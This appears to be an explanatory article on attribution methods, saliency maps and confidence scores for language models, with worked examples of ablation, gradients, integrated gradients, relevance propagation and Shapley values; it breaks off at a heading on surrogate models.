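# Token attribution, saliency maps and confidence scores as transparency tools for generative AI

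## What a language model computes and what these tools display

Token attribution, saliency maps and confidence scores accompany the output of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They are meant to help people judge that output, since a fluent answer looks much the same whether it is right or wrong. An attribution method gives each part of the input an attribution score, a number that represents its influence on a chosen piece of output. A saliency map, also called a heatmap, shades the input by those scores. A confidence score is a number or label that estimates how likely an output is to be correct.

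We can ask whether such a display accurately reflects the model, whether people like or trust it, and whether it helps them make better decisions. A tool can do well on one of these and badly on another. All three questions are easier to follow with some understanding of what the model computes.

### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers usually build the list of tokens by byte-pair encoding, which *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) explains with the string "abcababc". The most common neighbouring pair is "ab", so the procedure replaces it with a new symbol, d, which shortens the string to "dcddc". The most common pair is now "dc", which becomes e, leaving "ede". On large amounts of internet text, the same procedure gives most of the common words their own tokens. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear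 Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens.

Take the prompt "The dog chased the ball past the cat. What did the dog chase?" The right answer is the ball. Suppose the model has already written "The" and the next token is due. The model processes everything so far, the prompt and its own "The", and gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z₁ to zₙ into probabilities that add up to one:

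pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits taken from a worked example by Krishnamurthy. The exponentials of the three logits add up to about 11.2, and dividing each exponential by that sum gives the token's probability.

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.659 | −0.42 |
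| ball | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.242 | −1.42 |
| car | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.099 | −2.32 |

The software around the model then picks a token. It can always take the most likely one, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, which would produce "cat" about two times in three. A setting called temperature divides the logits before softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "cat" to 0.86, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.50, while the model's learned weights stay the same.

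If the model produces "cat", the software adds it to the input and runs the model again. This run produces a full stop, and the next produces a special token that ends the answer. A token's generation probability is the probability the model gave it when producing it, and tools usually report the logarithm of this number. Nothing in this loop corrects earlier tokens, so if the answer continued, every later token would depend on the mistaken "cat". Krishnamurthy describes some fabricated answers as drift of this kind, in which each step is fluent but the answer as a whole moves further from the facts. Some newer models, called diffusion language models, work on a whole stretch of text at once, but the token-by-token design still dominates, according to Baptista and colleagues.

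### Three displays of the same answer

The finished answer, "The cat," is wrong. No current model would get such an easy sentence wrong, but the example is short enough to show each display in full. The figures below are illustrative, except for the 0.659 calculated above.

A saliency map estimates how much each part of the input affected the output. One way to make one is ablation, which means removing part of the input and measuring how the output changes. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, gives the basic method, which is to record the probability of the output, remove one token, run the model again, and use the drop in probability as that token's score. Applied to words in the first sentence of the prompt, with "cat" as the output to explain, this method might give these results.

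| Word removed | Probability of "cat" without it | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| chased | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| dog | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| ball | 0.90 | −0.24 |

The map would shade "cat" darkly and "chased" lightly. The negative score for "ball" means that the word made the wrong answer less likely, which a map in a single colour might not show. Earlier parts of the answer can also be shaded, because each output token depends on them as well as on the prompt. Tenney, Mullins and colleagues built such a display at Google and described it in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (2024). When a user clicks on a word or sentence of the output, the display shades each part of the preceding text according to its score.

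Shading of uncertain tokens uses only the model's output probabilities. If the model generates "The", "cat" and the full stop with probabilities of 0.98, 0.659 and 0.95, the display highlights "cat", the only position where the model assigned much probability to other tokens.

A single confidence score covers the whole answer. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.61, the model's probability of producing exactly this text. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so twenty tokens at 0.95 each give 0.36. A tool may therefore average the log-probabilities instead, which here is equivalent to 0.85 per token, or ask the model to state how sure it is. A score is calibrated if it matches the share of such answers that prove correct, and the arithmetic alone cannot show whether 61% or 85% does.

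| Display | Where the marking appears | What a reader can hope to learn | For "The cat." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | On the input | Which words influenced this output? | "cat" dark, "chased" light |
| Uncertainty shading | On the output | At which words was another choice likely? | "cat" highlighted |
| Confidence score | Beside the answer | How likely is the answer to be right? | 61% |

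### Influence and correctness

The saliency map in this example is accurate, because the word "cat" in the prompt did push the model towards "cat" in the answer. The model also relied on the correct passage, the only one it had, but misread it. If the sentence had been "The dog chased the cat past the ball", the same answer would have been right and the map could have looked much the same. The map shows only how much each word influenced the answer, so a reader can't tell from it whether the model read the sentence correctly.

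A confidence score does address correctness, but it can be high for a false answer, as the 61% here shows. This fits Krishnamurthy's definition of hallucination as a false claim to which the model assigns a high probability. Generation probability measures how expected a piece of text is, so a common misconception can score highly.

Experiments confirm that the source a model draws on matters, and that drawing on the right one is not enough. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a small classifier on the internal states of three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to tell whether an answer came from the supplied text or from what the model had learned in training. They then posed questions that only one of those sources could answer. Errors rose by up to about 70% when the model needed its training but followed an irrelevant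 passage, and by about 30% when the passage held the answer but the model relied on its training. Many errors remained even when the model used the right source.

*TRACE* (2026) reports a similar gap in models that answer questions about sound recordings. In 23.6% to 38.6% of cases, depending on the model, attribution fell on the sounds the question was about, but its dominant direction favoured a wrong answer. The models also changed their answer on 9.3% to 20.1% of variations that should have made no difference, while the attribution barely changed. Comparing the attribution maps in those cases would have given little indication that the answers differed.

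### Influence and support

Many systems now retrieve documents, write an answer from them and attach a reference to each sentence. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) separates contributive attribution, which finds the sources that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support it. For the answer "The cat." a corroborative method should return nothing, because nothing in the prompt supports it. A contributive method would return the sentence that the model misread, which is what someone correcting the answer needs to see.

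A source can also support a claim without having caused the model to make it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" A model that learned the answer in training can write "Berlin" and then cite a retrieved document that agrees. The citation is correct but misrepresents where the answer came from. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. They consider a citation faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

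Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how often a 7-billion-parameter model would move its citation to a passage because words from its answer had been planted there. When asked who played the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of that answer into another retrieved passage, the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article on Ledger was still available. Citations moved to the passage with the planted words for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of questions drawn from Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set drawn from web pages.

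Wallat and colleagues had reported up to 57% with an earlier form of the test and a much larger model. That version counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared, and Khan and Bhuyan object that those words also appear in 60% to 74% of answers when nothing has been planted. Khan and Bhuyan's own rates are still indirect evidence, because they show that surface wording can decide a citation but not what the model used in the original, unaltered run.

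Conversely, a passage may fully support an answer and still score near zero, because the model learned the same fact in training and removing the passage changes nothing. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a documentation page that correctly describes a command in an older version of a programming library. A low score on that page could mean either that it is irrelevant or that it is redundant. A reader who discards low-scoring passages may therefore lose the best evidence for checking the answer.

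### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what influenced the model. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. A map for "The cat." that shaded "dog", "chased" and "ball" would look plausible, because a careful reader would use those words, but according to the scores above it would misdescribe the model. A faithful map can look odd when the model has relied on something that no person would.

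People can judge an explanation's plausibility by looking at it, but faithfulness is harder to judge because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly and compare. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers use indirect tests instead, which rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary from one task or model to another. Relying on plausibility is most dangerous when the reader has reason to defer to the system. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who accepts a convincing but unfaithful explanation from a diagnostic system without checking it, and so treats the patient wrongly.

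### What developers and users want to know

Developers usually turn to these displays after finding a fault. In a case that Tenney and colleagues describe, a model recommends quiche to a diner who cannot eat eggs. The saliency map highlights a worked example in the prompt that recommends onion soup to someone who dislikes onions, with the words "You have to try it". The developer corrects the example and runs the prompt again. Even a rough map can save time, because the rerun immediately tests the developer's guess. Tenney and colleagues say that most such methods do not causally predict what a model will do, and recommend them as a guide to where to look.

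A user reading an answer does not know whether it contains a fault, so it helps to know which statements need checking and where the evidence is. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives the example of a long report of an American football game and a question about the length of one kicker's shortest field goal. The model answers 21 yards. A map that highlights the three field goals in the report, of 27, 21 and 25 yards, lets a user confirm the answer in seconds. If the map left one of them out, the check would be much less useful, however faithful the rest of the map was. Confidence displays help the user decide, before that, whether to check at all and which words to start with.

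### What each method needs from the model

Who can produce these displays depends on their access to the model. Some attribution methods use gradients, which measure how much an output score would change if the numbers representing an input token changed slightly. Others use attention weights, which set how much each layer of the model draws on each earlier token. Both methods require access to the model's internals, but most of the strongest models are available only through a company's programming interface. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) points out that such interfaces give outsiders neither gradients nor attention weights. It distinguishes full access to the internals from access to logits and from access to text alone.

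Ablation requires only editing the input and comparing the outputs, so it works without access to the model's internals. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes how to do it at two levels of access. If the model's probabilities are available, the method computes the average log-probability of the original answer under each altered prompt. If only text is available, the model answers each altered prompt, and the method measures how similar the new answer is to the original.

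Comparing only the output text can miss effects that the probabilities show. In the toy example, removing "chased" lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.659 to 0.45, but if "cat" is still the most likely token and the software always picks the most likely token, the printed answer does not change. Ablation also requires at least one extra run of the model for every altered prompt, so testing a long document can take many runs.

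## Attribution from gradients and attention

Unlike ablation, methods that use the model's internals can score every input token at once, from one run or a few. A forward pass is an ordinary run from the input to the logits. A backward pass starts from one chosen output number and works back through the layers to compute the gradient of that number with respect to everything that fed into it.

### Choosing the target

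The number a developer chooses to explain is called the target, and the meaning of the attribution scores depends on it. For the answer "The cat." in the earlier example, the target could be the probability of "cat" (0.659), its logit (2.0), or the difference between its logit and that of "ball" (2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0).

Using the probability of "cat" as the target causes two problems. The probability depends on every token in the vocabulary, so a word in the prompt can score highly just for making "car" less likely. It also barely changes when the model is nearly certain. A small rise in the logit of "cat" raises its probability p at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.22 at p = 0.659 but only 0.001 at p = 0.999. Using the logit as the target avoids the second problem, but a word can then score highly without changing any probability. If a word adds 1 to all three logits, the logit of "cat" rises from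 2 to 3 while its probability stays the same.

Subtracting one logit from the other cancels anything that raises both equally. The rest of the vocabulary drops out too, because

z(cat) − z(ball) = log( p(cat) / p(ball) )

A difference of 1.0 means that "cat" is e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely as "ball", whatever the probability of "car". Attribution scores for this difference show which words raised the likelihood of "cat" relative to "ball", and so explain why the model wrote "cat" instead. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, use this method to study wrong answers on standard benchmarks.

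The contrast is useful because each predicted word has to meet many requirements at once. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, gave GPT-2 the text "Can you stop the dog from", which the model continued with "barking". A map for "barking" alone usually gives the top score to the word just before it, "from". That word matters because it calls for a verb in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would also fit. The evidence for "barking" was "dog" when the alternative was "crying", and "stop" when the alternative was "walking". Someone therefore has to choose the alternative, and the map depends on that choice.

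Yin and Neubig also used pairs of sentences in which a known word determines the correct grammar, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and the same sentence with "himself". Contrastive scores generally identified that word better than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random numbers. The test assumes that the model relies on the same word that determines the grammar. In a small study, ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had produced. They were right 61.4% of the time without a map, 64.0% with an ordinary gradient map and 65.6% with its contrastive version. When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, they were right only 52% of the time with the contrastive map, close to the 50% expected by chance.

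### Gradient norm and gradient times input

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that often runs to thousands. For a target F, the gradient with respect to token i's embedding xᵢ is a list gᵢ of the same length. A saliency map needs one number per token, and there are two simple ways to get it:

gradient norm = ‖gᵢ‖

gradient times input = gᵢ · xᵢ

The norm is the size of the gradient. Yin and Neubig add the absolute values of its entries, while Tenney and colleagues take the square root of the sum of squares. Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adds the products. For a token with embedding (2, −1) and gradient (0.3, 0.5), the norm is 0.8 by absolute values or 0.58 by squares, but gradient times input is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Changing this embedding could affect the target substantially, although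 its current value contributes little.

Gradient times input can be negative, so unlike a gradient norm, it can separate words that supported the output from words that counted against it. It estimates how much the target would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the target changes linearly along the way. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that researchers who study the internal mechanisms of models later rediscovered the method and named it attribution patching. Each score takes one forward and one backward pass to cover every token in the prompt, and Tenney and colleagues chose both for their interactive tool because they take so little computation.

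### Saturation and integrated gradients

The straight-line assumption fails when the target levels off. Let f(x) = min(x, 1), which rises with x up to 1 and then stays flat. Compare the input x = 2 with a baseline of 0, which stands for the absence of the input. The output rises from f(0) = 0 to f(2) = 1, entirely because of x. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient is 0, and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0.

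Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this example to argue for a method they called integrated gradients. It averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline x′ to the input x, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so its average is 0.5. Integrated gradients therefore gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the true change in the output.

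Software approximates the integral using evenly spaced points, each needing a forward and a backward pass. Five points in the example (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2) give 0.8, and 25 points give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5%, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. A developer can check the result because the exact scores for all inputs must add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. For text, the formula scores each number in a token's embedding, and the token's score is the sum of those scores.

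Sundararajan and colleagues justified integrated gradients by listing properties that any good attribution should have, including completeness. These properties still leave a choice between methods. Take F = min(x₁, x₂), a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit, because x₁ is smaller than x₂ all along the path. Switching on one input at a time and averaging over both orders gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly points out that the proofs that single out integrated gradients all fix the path and the class of methods in advance.

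### The baseline for text

For pictures, a black image is a reasonable baseline to represent "nothing there". Text has no obvious equivalent, and the choice of baseline can change the map. Suppose three words in the prompt contribute additively to the logit difference between "cat" and "ball", while the other words stay fixed. With a baseline of zeros, each word's score is its full contribution. Another common baseline is the embedding of the padding token, which fills unused space when software processes texts of different lengths together. If that embedding would contribute 0.4 in each position, all three scores drop by 0.4.

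| Word | Score with zero baseline | Score with padding baseline |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| chased | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| ball | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Total | 1.0 | −0.2 |

Both columns satisfy completeness, yet "chased" supports the answer in one and counts against it in the other.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended an all-zero embedding as the baseline for text. They acknowledged that it is not a valid input, but reasoned that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. For models that learn by filling in blanks, such as BERT, another option is the mask token that marks a blank. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) prefers the mask to padding because the padding embedding is untrained and could lie close to some words by accident. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also prefers the mask, but for nearly the opposite reason, suggesting that training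 may have altered the padding embedding. Its measurements favour the mask for longer texts. A good baseline should produce an output near zero, and with texts of up to 100 tokens the output was 0.07 for masks and 1.12 for padding. With a single token the two were almost equal, at 1.36 and 1.40.

Models that write one token at a time usually have no mask token to use as a baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which applies integrated gradients to a diffusion model trained with masks, notes that token-by-token models never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. The points along the path are just as unfamiliar to the model, since a blend of a word and a row of zeros is not a word. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) concludes that integrated gradients performs poorly on large language models for this reason. A map made this way should at least list its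 settings, because *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) counts eight versions of the method from just two targets, two baselines and two numbers of steps.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, needs no path of intermediate inputs. It starts with the value of the target and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, and continues down to the input tokens. In a layer that adds up weighted inputs, unit j has the value zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ. It passes its share, or relevance, Rⱼ down in proportion to what each input contributed:

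Rᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢxᵢRⱼ / (zⱼ + ε)

The small number ε prevents division by zero. If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a unit with a value of 2 and a relevance of 4, they receive relevance of 6 and −2, which still adds up to 4. Under this principle, called conservation, the relevance in every layer adds up to the original logit, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains.

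Transformers, the design behind most current language models, include steps that this rule does not fit. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, worked out new rules for them. An attention layer multiplies weights by values, both of which depend on the input, so AttnLRP gives each factor half of the relevance. Normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers between steps, pass relevance on unchanged, because the usual linear approximation would lose about 99% of it there. For the softmax inside attention, with inputs xᵢ, outputs sᵢ and incoming relevance R′ᵢ, the rule is

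Rᵢ = xᵢ(R′ᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

Some relevance is lost at the softmax step. Softmax over N entries gives each entry 1/N even when all its inputs are zero, and Achtibat and colleagues argue that no input should get credit for that part. Most earlier versions enforced strict conservation here, which could make the calculation unstable. *Revisiting LRP* finds that existing transformer versions also lose relevance because they ignore positional encoding, the numbers that mark each token's position in the text.

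AttnLRP takes one forward and one backward pass, or two forward passes and one backward if the software saves memory by recomputing intermediate results. The same passes also produce scores for the units inside the model. Achtibat and colleagues traced the small model Phi-1.5's prediction that the ice bear lives in the "Arctic" to a unit that responds to text about cold. When they switched that unit off and amplified one linked to sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store.

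Sundararajan and colleagues objected to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) because two networks that compute the same function can receive different scores, depending on how each network is built. This is a defect in a measure of how the input affects the output, but it matters less to a developer who wants to follow the calculation through one particular network.

### Attention weights and the dispute over them

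Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. At each layer, the model compares a list of numbers for the current position, the query q, with a key kᵢ for each token it can draw on. Softmax turns the comparisons into weights, and the output o is a weighted sum of further lists called values:

λᵢ = softmaxᵢ(q · kᵢ / √d)  and  o = Σᵢ λᵢvᵢ

Here d is the length of the query. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads.

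The weights λᵢ look like ready-made attribution scores because they are positive, add up to one and require no computation beyond the forward pass. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced attention for machine translation in 2014, and their maps of the weights matched translated words with their counterparts in the original sentence. Similar maps soon became a popular way to explain other models. Sundararajan and colleagues were already sceptical of this use in 2017. The networks of that time also carried a running memory from word to word, so an input word could affect the output without going through attention.

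In 2019 Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*, a set of tests on text classifiers. According to Bau Lab, they found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based scores, and that very different sets of weights led to the same prediction. They argued that if contradictory maps fit the same output equally well, there is little reason to accept any one of them as the explanation.

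Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They pointed out that a prediction can have several valid explanations, so a second map does not refute the first. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights one example at a time, detached from the network that normally computes them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention, and the resulting weights were less useful to a simpler model than those from ordinary training. On some datasets, weighting every word equally worked about as well as using learned weights, so those datasets were a poor test for either side.

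Part of the disagreement was about what an explanation has to do. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that learned attention can carry real information about a task. However, the case against raw attention is stronger when the goal is to map which prompt words influenced an answer. After a few layers, each position mixes information from many tokens, so a high weight on a position is not the same as a high weight on the word that started there. Attention weights also leave out the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and, according to research that Achtibat and colleagues cite, store much of a model's factual knowledge.

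Abnar and Zuidema addressed the mixing problem in 2020 with attention rollout, which multiplies the attention tables of successive layers:

Ã⁽ˡ⁾ = A⁽ˡ⁾ Ã⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾

A⁽ˡ⁾ holds the attention weights of layer l, averaged over its heads. Because every layer adds its output to its input, these weights are then averaged with a table that links each token only to itself. If the second of two tokens puts a weight of 0.6 on the first in both layers of a small model, this adjustment halves the weight to 0.3 and leaves 0.7 with the second token. After two layers, the first token's share is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51.

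According to Bau Lab, rollout agrees better with ablation and gradients than raw attention does. But it gives the same map for every possible next token, so it cannot explain why a model chose "cat" rather than "ball". It also cannot show that a word counted against the answer. AT2, a later method, keeps the attention weights but learns how much weight to give each head.

### Grad-ELLM

Gradients can supply the link to a particular output that attention lacks. Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, introduced, multiplies the attention a token receives by the effect of its value on the next token's logit F. At one layer, the score of token i is

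Hᵢ = ReLU( Σ_c w_c λᵢ v_ic ),  where w_c = ∂F/∂o_c

The index c runs over the entries of the attention output o, and ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. Suppose the gradient w is (1, −2). A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of (0.2, 0.4) scores 0.9 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.54, which becomes 0. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a value of (0.5, 0.1) scores 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.24. Raw attention would rank the first token higher, but only the second appears on the Grad-ELLM map.

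Softmax tends to concentrate attention on a few tokens, so Huang and Chan replace its weights with the query-key comparisons, rescaled from 0 to 1. They then combine the scores from a chosen number of layers. In their timings on film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method took almost no longer than reading off attention.

| Method | Passes for one output token | Seconds per review |
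|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 1 forward | 0.31 |
| Grad-ELLM | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.32 |
| Gradient norm | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.63 |
| Gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 16 forward, 16 backward | 6.45 |
| AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | not timed |

The 16 steps for integrated gradients are fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, so a more accurate version would take even longer.

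Grad-ELLM uses ReLU, which discards the evidence against an output, such as the word "ball" in the running example. Its derivation also leaves out the feed-forward layers, because it treats each layer's output as the layer's input plus its attention output. Huang and Chan report that Grad-ELLM had the best average on one of their two measures of faithfulness but not on the other. They used those same measures to choose the number of layers separately for each model and dataset, which may have inflated its scores.

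### One map for a whole answer

The methods described so far explain one output token at a time. In a full answer, each output token has its own scores for all the tokens before it, as *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes. A 200-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt therefore produces more than 200,000 scores, which a readable display has to condense.

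One solution is to choose a target that covers the whole answer. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the sum of the log-probabilities of all the output tokens. With gradient times input, this gives the same map as adding up the maps for each token's log-probability, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The same is not true of the gradient norm, because gradients that point in opposite directions cancel out before the software measures their size. Using the summed target also requires only one backward pass. The tool by Tenney and colleagues uses this approach for any output tokens the user selects.

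Other methods score each output token and combine the results afterwards. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) averages AttnLRP scores over all the steps. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which also uses second derivatives, combines the scores for a chosen span, and the computation required grows roughly in proportion to the span's length.

A map that averages scores across output tokens doesn't show which part of the answer a word influenced. A word that scores +0.6 for one output token, −0.6 for another and zero for the rest averages zero, the same as a word with no influence. Averaging also shrinks strong local effects, so a score of 0.8 for one token in a 200-token answer becomes 0.004 if the other scores are zero. To investigate one wrong date in a long paragraph, a developer should compute attribution scores for the date alone.

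Influence can also pass through the model's own text. Suppose a model first writes "The dog chased the cat" as a reasoning step and then answers "cat". The answer may depend mostly on the reasoning, with little direct influence from the prompt. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* discards scores on generated tokens, so its map would miss most of the influence on "cat". *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) keeps the scores from every earlier token to every later one and uses them to trace influence forward through the text. If the scores multiply at each step, a score of 0.8 from the prompt to the reasoning and 0.5 from the reasoning to the answer give an indirect influence of 0.4.

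Most readers want scores for words or sentences, not for fragments of words. Tenney and colleagues add up the token scores within each segment, so a passage of 100 tokens at 0.01 each outranks a single word at 0.6. They warn that long segments can look more important than they are, although the important segments were still easy to spot in their informal trials. Dividing by length would correct this but understate the importance of a long passage in which one phrase determined the answer.

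## Attribution by removing parts of the prompt

Ablation can score whole sentences as easily as single tokens, but the results depend on which parts of the prompt the developer removes together and what, if anything, replaces them.

### Leave-one-out and redundant evidence

The scores for "The cat." in the toy example came from the simplest form of ablation, leave-one-out, which removes one part at a time. Let v(S) be the probability of the original output when the prompt contains only the parts in the set S, and let N be the full set. The score of part i is

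v(N) − v(N without i)

A prompt of 98 sentences takes 98 extra runs of the model.

Leave-one-out fails when two parts carry the same information. In an example from the tutorial for Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods, a model predicts the hobbies of Dave, a lawyer who lives in Palm Coast, Florida. Suppose it predicts golf for anyone who is a lawyer or lives in Palm Coast. Removing either "lawyer" or "Palm Coast" changes nothing, because the other is still there. Both phrases score 0, although together they account for the whole prediction.

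*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gives the opposite case, in which the output needs both parts. Removing either part destroys the prediction, so each gets full credit and the scores add up to 2 for an effect of 1. The Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players, avoids both errors.

| | Golf if either phrase is present | Golf only if both are present |
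|---|---|---|
| v with neither phrase | 0 | 0 |
| v with one phrase | 1 | 0 |
| v with both phrases | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out score of each phrase | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each phrase | 0.5 | 0.5 |

To compute it, imagine adding the parts to an empty prompt one by one and crediting each with the change it causes. If "lawyer" comes first, it raises the probability of golf from 0 to 1 and "Palm Coast" adds nothing. In the other order, "Palm Coast" gets all the credit. The average over both orders is 0.5 each. For n parts, the formula is

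φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out part i, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the parts in which exactly the parts in S come before i. Shapley values add up to v(N) minus the value of the empty prompt, the same completeness property that integrated gradients has. Parts that contribute equally to every set get equal scores, and a part that never changes the value gets zero.

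Shapley values are the same in both columns of the table, so a developer cannot tell from them whether deleting "lawyer" alone would change the answer. Leave-one-out shows this correctly in both cases. It is better to use the two methods together than to choose between them.

### Approximating Shapley values

Each part can be present or absent, so n parts form 2ⁿ possible prompts. Testing them all takes 1,024 runs for ten parts, about a million for 20, and about 3 × 10²⁹ for 98 sentences. One solution is to use fewer, larger parts. Captum's example groups Dave's city with his state and his name with his pronoun, which leaves three parts and eight prompts.

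Another way to reduce the number of runs is to sample random orders of the parts. The software adds the parts one at a time in each order and averages the changes each part produces. With 20 parts, a hundred orders take about 2,000 runs instead of a million. Quadrupling the number of orders roughly halves the typical error.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, sample sets of tokens instead of orders. Their method tests every prompt with exactly one token missing, plus a random selection of other sets. It generates an answer to each prompt and compares the words with those of the original answer. A token's score is the average similarity when the token is present minus the average when it is absent. This leaves out the weights in the Shapley formula, so even unlimited sampling would not generally produce exact Shapley values. Without the extra random sets, the scores rank tokens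 exactly as leave-one-out does and so miss redundant evidence. Horovicz and Goldshmidt found that adding random sets improved accuracy only once they sampled at least 40% of all possible sets, which for 20 tokens means more than 400,000 runs.

Another experiment tested whether TokenSHAP gives low scores to random words inserted into prompts. The original words scored 0.033 higher than the inserted ones on average. In the same experiment, randomly assigned scores gave a difference of 0.017, where the expected difference is zero, so chance could account for about half of TokenSHAP's margin.

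Naudot and colleagues describe a compromise that takes fewer runs. It computes Shapley values inside a small window of neighbouring parts and keeps everything outside the window. With 20 parts and a window of three, this takes at most 144 runs. But if "lawyer" and "Palm Coast" are too far apart to fit in one window, the method never removes both at once, so both score 0 again.

Shapley scores may not add up to the total effect when the model's answers are randomly sampled. The Shapley formula uses the value of each set several times, with plus and minus signs that should cancel, but the values differ if the software generates a new answer each time. Naudot and colleagues ensure that the scores add up by storing the first result for each set and reusing it, though a stored answer may still be an unusual one.

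### Finding tokens that matter together

Some outputs change substantially only when several tokens are removed at once. *XPrompt* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". If either "doctor" or "patient" is removed, the model can infer it from the other, so leave-one-out gives its highest score to "his".

Joint prompt attribution (JoPA) searches for the group of k tokens whose removal most reduces the probability of the original output. Testing every group is impractical, since a 100-token prompt contains 161,700 groups of three. JoPA therefore computes the gradient once and starts by masking the k tokens with the largest gradients. It then repeatedly swaps a masked token for an unmasked one, favouring those with large gradients, and keeps the swap if the original output becomes less likely.

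Chang and colleagues masked three tokens in each of about 110 news prompts. Masking the tokens JoPA chose reduced the probability of Llama 2's original output to 60% of its earlier value, compared with 91% for the tokens that leave-one-out ranked highest and 94% for random tokens. The two methods were closer with another model, Vicuna, at 32% for JoPA and 38% for leave-one-out. This test favours JoPA because JoPA searches for the same drop in probability that the test measures. With Llama 2, masking JoPA's tokens also changed the meaning of the answers more than the other methods did, but with Vicuna the difference between the methods was negligible.

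JoPA returns a group of tokens without scoring each token's contribution, and the user has to choose the size of the group. It also needs gradients, so it does not work through a company's programming interface, or API.

### Fitting a surrogate model

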